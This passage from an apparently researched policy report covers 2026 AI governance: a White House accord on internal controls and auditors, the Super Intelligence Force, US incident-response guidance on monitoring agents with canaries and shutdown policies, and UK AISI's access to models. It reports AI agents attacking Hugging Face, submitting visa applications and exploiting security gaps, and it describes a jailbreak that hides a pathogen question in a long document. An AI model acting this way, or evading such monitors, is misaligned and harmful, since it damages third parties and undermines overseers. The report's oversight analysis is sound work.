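The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. One company could therefore hire engineers and give them its raw logs, while another hired consultants to interview its staff and read its policies. Both companies could say they had an external auditor, but only the engineers would have much chance of finding the fault at the second training site.

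The company also chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audit. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors work to common standards, and listed companies must publish the results. An AI auditor who wants to keep a client has few such rules to cite when managers object to a finding. California passed laws this autumn creating a process for validating AI auditors, which could help other states and companies judge who is qualified.

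None of the layers requires a company to publish what its auditors find. In that respect the accord is weaker than the 2023 White House commitments, in which companies promised to publish reports on significant new models. Some findings should stay private, because a description of an unrepaired weakness could help an attacker. But a company could publish the auditor's name, what the auditor examined and how many serious problems remain open, which would reveal little that an attacker could use.

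The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. Customers, investors and employees can still put pressure on the company, but without published findings they may not know about the breach.

The accord gives no outsider the power to stop a release. If an auditor warned the board committee the day before a launch that the model's controls had failed, the company could still release the model without breaching the accord, provided it was working on a repair. By contrast, the companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised not to release a model if they could not bring its risks below their own thresholds.

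The board committee could stop a release if the rest of the board had given it that authority, so its independence will matter a great deal. But a founder who controls most of a company's votes can usually replace uncooperative directors.

### The case for self-policing

Trump likes the accord mainly because the companies take responsibility for themselves. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters after the meeting, according to ABP Live. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step".

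An accord has some advantages over a law. A law on internal controls might have taken years to pass, while six competitors agreed to the accord's controls in an afternoon. Zuckerberg and Musk signed too, although both had reportedly urged Trump in May to drop an order on voluntary testing. Musk denies having done so. Nobody yet knows which methods of monitoring AI agents work best, so a detailed law could force companies to keep using a poor one.

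This is a good argument for leaving the methods open, but it does not explain why the accord sets no duty to publish or to notify the victims of an attack. Those duties would not depend on which monitor a company used.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has defended the administration's approach by comparing it with financial regulation. He told the Wall Street Journal that regulators such as the Federal Reserve and the SEC had worked out risk models with the industry, according to El Cronista. But those regulators also have legal powers over the firms they talk to, and nobody has comparable powers over the accord's signatories. The comparison therefore supports cooperation backed by law better than it supports self-policing.

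According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. But Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, even though some industry leaders have asked for it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, therefore takes the accord to mean that the US will stick to self-regulation.

The companies' regular meetings on standards could fill some of the gaps in the text, for example by producing a common test for monitors. The meetings could also get the companies into legal trouble, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Agreeing on how to test a monitor would carry less legal risk than agreeing on when to release a model.

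### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Clayton chairs it, and the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. As of early October, the White House had released nothing that gave the group a role in enforcing the accord.

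It has since taken on at least some role in carrying out the accord. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, are to run a working group on the accord, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The group held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. Counting from that meeting, the deadline is 12 February 2027.

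The Super Intelligence Force will give Trump a report on the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which describes the charter from media reports, lists Vice President JD Vance as a member. It lists David Sacks, the former AI czar who warned Trump against the June order, as an outside participant.

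The Force also asked the president's council of science advisers for a separate report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other uses of AI that can be either peaceful or harmful; and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The third is closest to the accord because it concerns whether companies can keep their own systems in check.

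The Force first acted in response to an incident at the State Department. A department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The Force's leaders then warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports, weak remedies or attempts to avoid responsibility, Stan reported.

The summer's delays make this demand reasonable. The warning was not based on any new law, and Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. But companies are unlikely to ignore the warning, because they know from the June export controls on Anthropic that the government can act suddenly when it is unhappy.

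Michael is to build a system through which companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The charter reportedly also includes the question of whether the law should require such warnings. A duty to report would fill one of the accord's largest gaps, especially if it set a deadline and required companies to tell both the government and the organisations that an agent had attacked.

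Some Democrats doubt that the Force will achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or be a public-relations exercise. It is too early to judge Gottheimer's criticism, but Trahan's is hard to answer because Trump or a later president could dissolve the group and drop its demands.

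### Ten practices for incidents

On 16 October, the day after the Force's first meeting, three government bodies published guidance on agents that exceed their instructions. CAISSI wrote it with the NSA and CISA, which also share responsibility for the June order's review framework. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents:

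| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and secure the monitors |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before the agents resume |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

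The guidance is much more specific than the accord. A company should give an agent access only to the systems its task requires, send network traffic through a monitored gateway and limit communication between agents to approved channels. The last measure addresses what went wrong in the Hugging Face attack. Companies should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit security mistakes, so the engineer in the earlier example could not rely on the agent overlooking an open connection.

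Under some of the later practices, companies should try to defeat their own monitors, and they can plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has reached a place it should not be. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* also describes shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. After an incident, a company should check that its monitoring and shutdown systems work before restarting the agents.

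The ten practices could give the accord's auditors part of the method they lack. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance recommends that companies work with independent outside auditors and start or resume a training run only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risks. An auditor could turn much of this into a checklist. The guidance would help less with biological or chemical threats because it is about agents that act without instructions, while a model that answers a question from someone planning a poisoning is doing what its user asked.

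The agencies define an "SI control incident" as a case in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. An agent that attacks the wrong company while trying to pass a test would count. If the agent attacked because a criminal had hidden an instruction in a web page it read, the case would not count, because the agencies would treat the attack as instructed.

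The Mitiga executive objects to this exclusion in TechRadar, and argues that the agencies wrote for AI developers and neglected victims. The definition is useful for engineers, who need different remedies for an agent that misbehaves and one that a criminal has hijacked. But the victim suffers the same damage either way, so a reporting system based only on this definition would miss serious cases. His broader complaint goes a little too far, because one of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, and elsewhere in the guidance the agencies tell companies to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents.

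Reporting is mostly optional. Companies must follow existing laws on reporting cyberattacks, but the agencies ask them to share details of control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA voluntarily. The request is softer than the Force's warning a few days earlier that it would not tolerate delays. A company that wants good relations with Washington would be wise to heed that warning. It may not know which office to contact first, since Michael's reporting system would add another, and CAISSI has little money or staff to handle a large number of reports.

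### The first deadlines

The accord itself contained few, if any, dates to hold the companies to. On 3 December, members of the Force met representatives of the signatories and agreed on the first ones. CNA quotes the White House's wording:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to | White House wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up the second and third layers | "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" |
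| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" and "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards | "having in place minimum internal standards for internal controls" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a first review by the board committee | "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" to review compliance |

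Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. It does, because anyone can now ask a company on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor, and the answer will be yes or no. Most of the accord's wording doesn't allow such a clear answer.

The other deadlines are less strict. Companies have to announce a process for introducing controls by the end of December, but the controls need not be working by then. The standards due a month later are "internal", which suggests that each company may write its own. The board review by 31 January is only an aim, so a company whose committee had not met by then could say that it had tried to meet the deadline.

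The order of the deadlines is also awkward. Auditors should be in place by 31 December, but the minimum standards are not due until a month later, so an auditor who starts on time may at first have no agreed standards to check against. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due. If a company finishes its standards that day, its directors can review its plans but will have little evidence of how well the controls work.

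Outsiders may learn more from which auditors the companies choose than from the dates. CNA did not name any auditors in its report of the meeting. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a general consultancy to review its paperwork, but it would do much more by hiring a group that has experience testing frontier models and letting it see raw logs and unreleased systems.

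## How has the UK government dealt with AI companies in 2026?

The UK government, which is not a party to the White House accord, spent much of 2026 trying to make sure that UK AISI still received new models to test. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, also wanted to use the institute's expertise to lead an international agreement on AI. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attends Cabinet.

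### The model Britain did not get

The arrangement still seemed to be working on 16 June, when a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, with relaxed safeguards and access limited to approved partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had not let UK AISI test the model, though it had let similar American organisations do so. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests. British officials reportedly feared a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies. In public, the Cabinet Office pointed out that the institute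 had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

When Anthropic announced the model, it wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. So Anthropic was already coordinating foreign access with Washington before anyone reported a White House request.

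Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, confirmed the gap in mid-September in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. In a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), Byrne had already complained that the institute took almost two months to answer his committee's request for a meeting, and then offered a date when MPs would be away.

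The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes De Zoete as writing that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1 at the time of the release. Anthropic had therefore not singled out Britain. He also assured MPs that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This assurance does not cover every important model, so it allows for more gaps like this one.

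### What the White House asked for

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes the two sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The administration official said Washington wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

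A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. All the sources spoke anonymously, but they include officials on both sides, so the request very probably happened. The British government said publicly only that the institute was still working closely with the US government and the companies.

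| Claim | Who supports it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release | De Zoete's letter | Confirmed on the record |
| UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release | UK AISI and OpenAI | Confirmed on the record |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to make UK AISI wait | Unnamed American and British officials | Very likely, but anonymous |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Inference from Politico's report and Anthropic's announcement | Plausible |
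| UK AISI lost access to new models more widely | Press reports and outside analysts | Ministers never confirmed it |
| UK AISI was testing the latest models by 12 October | Narayan | Confirmed on the record, with one model named |

In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) described the news as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. But Mint and Business Standard name only one model, Mythos 5.1, and Politico reported on a request about new models in general.

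UK AISI could still have tested a model before its public release if the American review ended early enough, so some later accounts overstate the request when they call it a ban. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 November and plans to release it on 5 December. If US agencies have exclusive access for 30 days, the British testers get the model on 1 December and have four days. They could run some automated tests, but they could hardly study how the model behaves on long tasks and also give the developer time to fix what they found. The institute had already complained that it had too little time with Astra.

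The American reason has some merit, because every extra organisation that holds a model skilled at hacking is another place it could leak from. But the official's description of a settled policy is hard to reconcile with earlier cases, in which UK AISI had access to Astra, Mythos and Fable before their releases. Either the US agencies had finished with those models first, or the US government had applied the policy less strictly.

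The request also fits what the White House was doing at home. In August, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed US government approval for the partners they admitted to their early-access programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, which CNBC's sources disputed. If those sources were right, a foreign government's testers were among many organisations that needed US approval.

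### The King's meeting at Dumfries House

A week before Politico's report, King Charles hosted AI leaders at Dumfries House in Ayrshire, the headquarters of his charity, The King's Foundation. *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026) reported beforehand that about 30 senior figures would attend and that the Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international questions, was organising the event.

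The Korea Times' *King Charles warns AI leaders of 'existential dangers'* (2026) lists the main guests at the meeting on 17 September, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. OpenAI sent its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and Anthropic sent its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar. Narayan represented the government. Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, also attended.

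Buckingham Palace also confirmed that China was represented, according to NDTV Profit's *King Charles III Urges Global AI Leaders To Establish Urgent Ethical Safeguards* (2026). Reporter.gr's *Ο βασιλιάς Κάρολος σε ρόλο διαμεσολαβητή*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, identifies the guest as the head of China's expert committee on AI governance. Britain used its position to bring together a Chinese official and the head of America's leading chipmaker, who would have been unlikely to discuss AI safety together in Washington that month.

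In his opening speech, the King called the substance and pace of AI development "intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure" and asked for enough control "before it is all too late", although a royal official had told Politico that he would listen and not offer his own views. The Korea Times' *The king and AI* (2026) reports that he asked his guests to consider the "fundamental principles" that should guide the technology, and how countries could agree on them.

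The guests disagreed about whether to slow AI development. Huang had criticised Amodei's call to slow down and argued that each company should test its own products and hold back any that were not ready. The meeting was not expected to produce a binding agreement, and neither Korea Times report mentions a joint text. According to Reporter.gr, Alan Woodward, a computer security professor at the University of Surrey, thought the meeting was meant to ensure that Britain and other countries did not leave AI governance to the United States alone.

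### Narayan's announcement of 12 October

Burnham took up the same theme at the UN General Assembly in New York the following week. He wanted the UK to be an "honest broker" between other countries, with UK AISI playing a leading role. He also went to see Trump, who dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". Politico published its report two days after the two men were due to meet.

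The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US government had changed its position after Narayan lobbied for access. The next day, at Imperial College London, Narayan said that UK AISI was conducting "rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Google had announced Argon on 30 September and restricted early access to it.

Narayan said that, from the gathering at Dumfries House to the talks at the UN, the government had been working with Washington and the companies "to retain access". By saying "retain", he could announce good news without admitting that the institute had lost any access. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access and that Narayan did not list every model the institute was testing.

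Narayan's speech shows that UK AISI had at least one of the newest American models before its wider release. But the only model he named was Google's, and Politico's report was about OpenAI and Anthropic. The speech therefore does not show that Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1, the only model that the institute is known to have missed.

The length of the dispute is also uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is also the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, so the figure may measure the gap between the two news stories rather than the time without access. UK AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 when it came out on 1 September, and Mint does not report when the White House made its request.

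A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit said Narayan credited the King's gathering with helping to secure the breakthrough. It may have helped, since he could speak there to senior people from three developers. But the companies were apparently following a White House request, and none of the guests named in the reports came from the US government, so they could at most have taken Britain's case to Washington. Direct talks with American officials, in New York or elsewhere, are a more likely explanation, though neither government has published what it offered or agreed to.

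Narayan spent the rest of the speech on defence. In two pilots, government teams had used frontier AI to find and fix more than a thousand weaknesses in public systems, and he wanted them to do more. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that UK AISI would also help develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. This defensive work gives Britain a practical reason to want new models early, because the people who defend government networks can learn from the institute's findings what to expect.

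Narayan also told developers, "if you can’t adequately control the risks, do not release the system." Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had already made a similar promise in 2024. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Her criticism is accurate. Narayan said the government would legislate wherever necessary, but on 12 October he asked the companies to behave well and did not say what would happen if they refused.

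### Questions about the government's closeness to Anthropic

On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to Narayan about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. In her letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient and what the rules were on reporting such incidents.

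Onwurah also asked about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. He had accepted a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to keep the ARIA post. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic.

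Clifford's two jobs raise a concern about the government as a whole, because ministers needed Anthropic's goodwill to get its next model in the same month that they had to decide whether one of its lobbyists could run a public agency. Even if they handled both matters properly, the public would have reason to wonder whether one affected the other. The two jobs are not evidence that Anthropic influenced UK AISI's findings, because ARIA does not test the company's models.

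### The calls and the letter of late November

Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis on Saturday 28 November. He asked both what they were seeing in their own research, how worried they were about the pace of progress, and what governments should do, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). When his office published this account two days later, Burnham had not yet spoken to Sam Altman but planned to in the coming days.

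On 29 November, UK AISI's directors gave the prime minister the institute's own assessment of the growing risks from AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). He asked them to publish the letter the next day.

The directors' main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. AI companies already use models to write code and run experiments for the next model. If people were no longer involved, each model could arrive faster than the last, possibly without anyone fully understanding how it had changed. The directors wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

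They concluded that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with potentially significant harm. They prefaced this with "we believe, though remain highly uncertain". Their warning deserves attention because they are specialists who have seen unreleased models, but it is a judgement about a trend rather than a test result.

The directors were more definite about current safety methods, writing that these have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". This claim is easier to defend because it does not require a forecast, and a company that disagreed could answer it by producing such evidence.

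On 30 November, Burnham read the conclusion, including the directors' words about uncertainty, to Parliament's Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He used stronger language himself, saying the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", though he added that he did not want to be alarmist.

### What Burnham announced

Burnham proposed four "guardrails", which he wants other governments to accept:

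- People can control AI, notice when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The UK takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI based on these ideas, and hopes leaders will sign it at their summit that November. He acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act.

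| Announcement | What it asks of AI companies | Does it bind them? |
|---|---|---|
| Four guardrails | Control their systems, disclose risks, report incidents and accept outside checks | No, they are principles for governments to negotiate |
| Manchester Compact | Depends on what G20 members agree | No, it is a proposal |
| International standards | Work on them with UK AISI | No, the institute will publish details for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami |
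| Offer of testing by UK AISI | Be open and let the institute evaluate their models | No, it is a request |
| Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham | Nothing | No, it coordinates ministers |
| £500 million from the Budget | Nothing | No, it is public spending |

The cyber security bill Burnham mentioned is aimed at essential services, data centres and IT providers, not the development of frontier models. So a developer could ignore everything he asked it to do on 30 November without breaking a new British rule.

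The £500 million comes on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, but it has to cover AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing. Burnham's office did not say how much UK AISI will get. Judging by the American centre's budget, UK AISI's is only around $80 million a year, so even a modest part of the new money could make a noticeable difference.

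The second and third guardrails look the most achievable because they resemble measures that American companies have recently accepted in the US. The accord there calls for external auditors, and the Super Intelligence Force wants early warning of incidents. A common international format for incident reports would save companies work and help governments compare them.

The first guardrail is much harder to meet. Burnham wants people to be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, but his advisers had just told him that nobody has reliable evidence that current methods will work on much more capable systems. A developer that applied the principle strictly might have to stop improving its models until it had such evidence. Burnham did not ask developers to do this. The value of the standards that UK AISI is preparing will depend mainly on how they deal with this problem. They could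 state what a company must demonstrate before it lets a model do more of the work of building its successor.

The other difficulty is getting the US to agree. G20 agreements normally depend on consensus, and Trump has rejected both international guardrails and a coordinated approach to regulation. He might only sign a compact that does little more than state good intentions, so one with firm duties might have to go ahead without the US, where most of the leading developers are based.

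Also on 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. He had a call with Burnham two days earlier, but WSOC-TV, which reported the delay, does not link the two, and Anthropic had its own reasons for caution after a year of incidents. The delay was voluntary and applied only to Anthropic, so other developers could continue developing their models.

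### Has Britain's approach worked?

Britain has achieved a good deal without legal powers. By October its testers were examining a new American model that few others could use. Burnham could reach two of the most important people in the industry by phone on a Saturday. The King could bring American developers and a Chinese official to the same house.

Companies and other governments pay attention to the institute mainly because of its skill. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), its staff come from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and by May 2026 they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested. One of the institute's researchers said that developers try to fix the problems and report back. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that other countries' institutes, including the American one, already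 use Inspect, the British institute's free software for running tests.

UK AISI's expertise gives the White House a reason to keep cooperating with it. The US government's own centre is short of money and leadership, so the White House would lose a valuable second opinion if it shut out UK AISI. A voluntary arrangement may also suit the companies, since they get skilled testing from a body that cannot fine them or delay their products.

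One argument against relying on this arrangement is that a request from the White House was enough to disturb it, without a law or a public order. Britain had no contract or statute to invoke in reply. OpenAI and Anthropic had to choose between disappointing the British institute and displeasing the US government, which can hurt them far more.

Washington could also turn a request into an order. In June the Commerce Department treated access to Anthropic's models as an export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls this interpretation novel, so a court might reject it. If the interpretation stands, the department could require a licence before an American company lets British officials use a model. Asked how long the restored access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence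 of any outcome".

Depending on companies for access could also affect what the institute publishes. Testers who need access to a company's next model have a reason to soften their criticism of the current one. There is little sign of this so far, and UK AISI has published unflattering results about both Mythos 5 and Astra. But the temptation would grow if access became scarcer, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether the institute had toned down a report or decided not to write one.

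Ministers are trying to reduce this dependence. In June the government told the Lords that it was investing £1.6 billion in British AI, with £500 million going directly into companies and £1.1 billion into a hardware plan. This could give Britain useful firms and chips, but it is unlikely to produce a rival to the leading American models soon. As a less expensive safeguard, Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to do more work that doesn't depend on early access, such as helping to set requirements for private testing firms and researching ways to trace what AI agents have done.

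That work would keep the institute useful during another dispute, but it would not replace testing a dangerous model before release. The most direct remedy may be for the two governments to add a maximum wait to the agreement that the British and American institutes made in April 2024, which already covers joint testing and shared access to models. British testers could, for example, receive each model within ten days of the American agencies. The US government could still break such a promise, but it would have to do so knowingly, and British ministers could cite the agreement when they complained.

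## Which coalitions and outside groups take part?

Most of the agreements described so far were between one government and a handful of companies. Academics, unions, campaigners, other governments and the companies' own staff have mostly had to work through larger groups. How much they can achieve depends on who sets the group's agenda and whether the group lasts, and two of the best-known American groups no longer exist.

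### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, started the AI Insight Forums in September 2023 because he thought ordinary committee hearings would be too slow for AI. He ran them with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four senators chose the subjects and the guests. By early December they had heard from more than 150 people in nine meetings on subjects such as jobs, elections, copyright and national security.

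At the first meeting, on 13 September, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives met union presidents and civil rights leaders. More than 60 senators attended but could submit questions only in writing, and Schumer kept the press out. Schumer said afterwards that every guest raised a hand when he asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI. It was easy for them to agree because "a role" could mean anything from a licensing agency to a research grant. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to technology billionaires lobbying senators in private.

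The four senators concluded the forums by publishing a "roadmap" in May 2024. They called for at least $32 billion a year of public spending on AI research outside defence, but left most questions about rules to the Senate's committees. The figure came from an official commission on AI and national security chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and a guest at the first forum. The AI Now Institute and other advocacy groups replied with a "shadow report" calling for firmer rules on the industry. Some of these critics had been guests at the forums themselves, so attending had not given them much influence over the result.

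### The Homeland Security board

In an executive order of October 2023, Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on the use of AI in power grids, transport and other essential services. Alejandro Mayorkas, the department's secretary, chaired it and named 22 members in April 2024. Thirteen ran companies. They included Altman, Dario Amodei, Satya Nadella, Sundar Pichai and Jensen Huang, as well as the heads of Delta Air Lines and the oil company Occidental, which use AI in systems that could hurt people if they failed. Mayorkas said he had deliberately left out social media companies, so Meta had no seat.

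In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that divides responsibility for safe AI among cloud providers, developers, operators of essential services, civil society and public bodies. It covered what a power company should do before connecting an AI system to its equipment, which the companies' White House promises had mostly not addressed. Two months later the Trump administration ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees. The framework remained available, but nobody on the board could check whether companies used it.

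### The NIST consortium

NIST founded the AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024 to bring together AI developers and users, researchers and civil society organisations. It became the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026 and is now the SI Consortium. The membership list from NIST (2024) includes a wide range of members. Those under the letter A alone include Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, universities, the safety research group Apollo Research and, as a provisional member, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's main union federation.

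NIST sets the consortium's agenda by deciding which task groups exist. When it renamed the consortium in May, NIST said the consortium would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote the use of American AI. The new task groups still include one on chemical and biological security, which NIST restarted from the consortium's earlier period. Another writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST then passes to the private bodies that decide the final text. Members of that group can therefore influence a standard before most people know it is being written.

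Membership is open to foreign organisations but not to individuals. NIST screens applicants and takes suitable ones in the order they apply, with no places reserved for unions or charities. Each member signs a research agreement that names every employee who will take part, even informally. A charity with five staff might reasonably decide this isn't worth the trouble, though a large company's lawyers can handle it easily.

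Members also give up some freedom to speak. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, they may describe their part in the consortium only in a fixed statement supplied in the agreement. NIST also tells members to send it drafts of opinion pieces for clearance before publishing them. These rules sensibly keep companies from advertising their products as approved by NIST, but they also make it harder for a member to complain publicly that the consortium has ignored it. Outsiders have no good way to find out whether members are being ignored, given the lack of published records that FedScoop noted.

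NIST expected the consortium's work to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests an earlier lull. One of the first products since then is the guidance on AI agents that NIST and two security agencies issued in October. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that members of the consortium's Task Group 8 gave feedback on it. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST had planned that group for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. Those organisations know the most about how agents escape from tests, but the guidance also describes their own conduct. An organisation that an agent has attacked would not obviously qualify, although it might have had strong views on how quickly a developer should notify those affected.

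### Two bodies outside government

In the first White House commitments of July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to set up or join a body for sharing safety standards and warnings. Five days later, they founded the Frontier Model Forum, which let them keep that promise. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The members fund the Forum and control its board, so they decide what it works on.

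In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information with one another:

- flaws that someone could exploit in a model or its safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to break into a developer's systems or misuse its models
- "capabilities of concern", meaning new abilities that could cause harm on a large scale.

Google might find that a user can get a dangerous question about a pathogen past its model's safeguards by hiding it in the middle of a long legal document. The same trick may well work on Claude and ChatGPT, because developers train their models in similar ways. Under the agreement, Google can warn its rivals before a criminal finds the trick. The arrangement depends on trust, because a company might withhold a warning that would embarrass it or reveal how its next model works. The Forum does not publish the warnings, so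 outsiders can't tell how often members use the agreement.

In 2025 the Forum published a series of technical reports on how to carry out the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. The reports cover how to set thresholds, test for dangerous capabilities and use outside assessors. They are useful to a new developer writing its first framework. They also give the largest companies an early chance to define good practice, and governments short of specialists may be tempted to adopt that definition.

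The Forum contributes to both governments' work but does not negotiate with them. The British government invited it to the Bletchley Park summit, and it belongs to the NIST consortium and comments on NIST's drafts. Each testing agreement is still between a government institute and a single developer.

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 and promised corporate and non-corporate members equal numbers of board seats. It has since grown to more than 100 members, including universities, news organisations and human rights groups. A week before the Bletchley Park summit, it published draft guidance on releasing large models safely and invited public comments. The guidance gave different advice for models that a company keeps on its own servers and models that anyone can download.

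| | Frontier Model Forum | Partnership on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2023 | 2016 |
| Members | Large AI developers | Companies, universities, media and civil society |
| Who controls the board | The member companies | Corporate and non-corporate members, in equal numbers at the founding |
| Main work | Private warnings and technical reports | Public guidance |
| Main weakness | No outsider can see whether members share what they should | Companies can sit through criticism and carry on as before |

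Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in 2020 because it had not seen the Partnership change how its corporate members behaved. Merging the Partnership with the Frontier Model Forum would not help much, because no company would describe an unrepaired flaw to a hundred organisations. A small group is the right place for urgent warnings, but it is poorly suited to deciding how much risk the public should accept, and the Forum's reports on thresholds come close to addressing that question.

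### "Pacing the Frontier"

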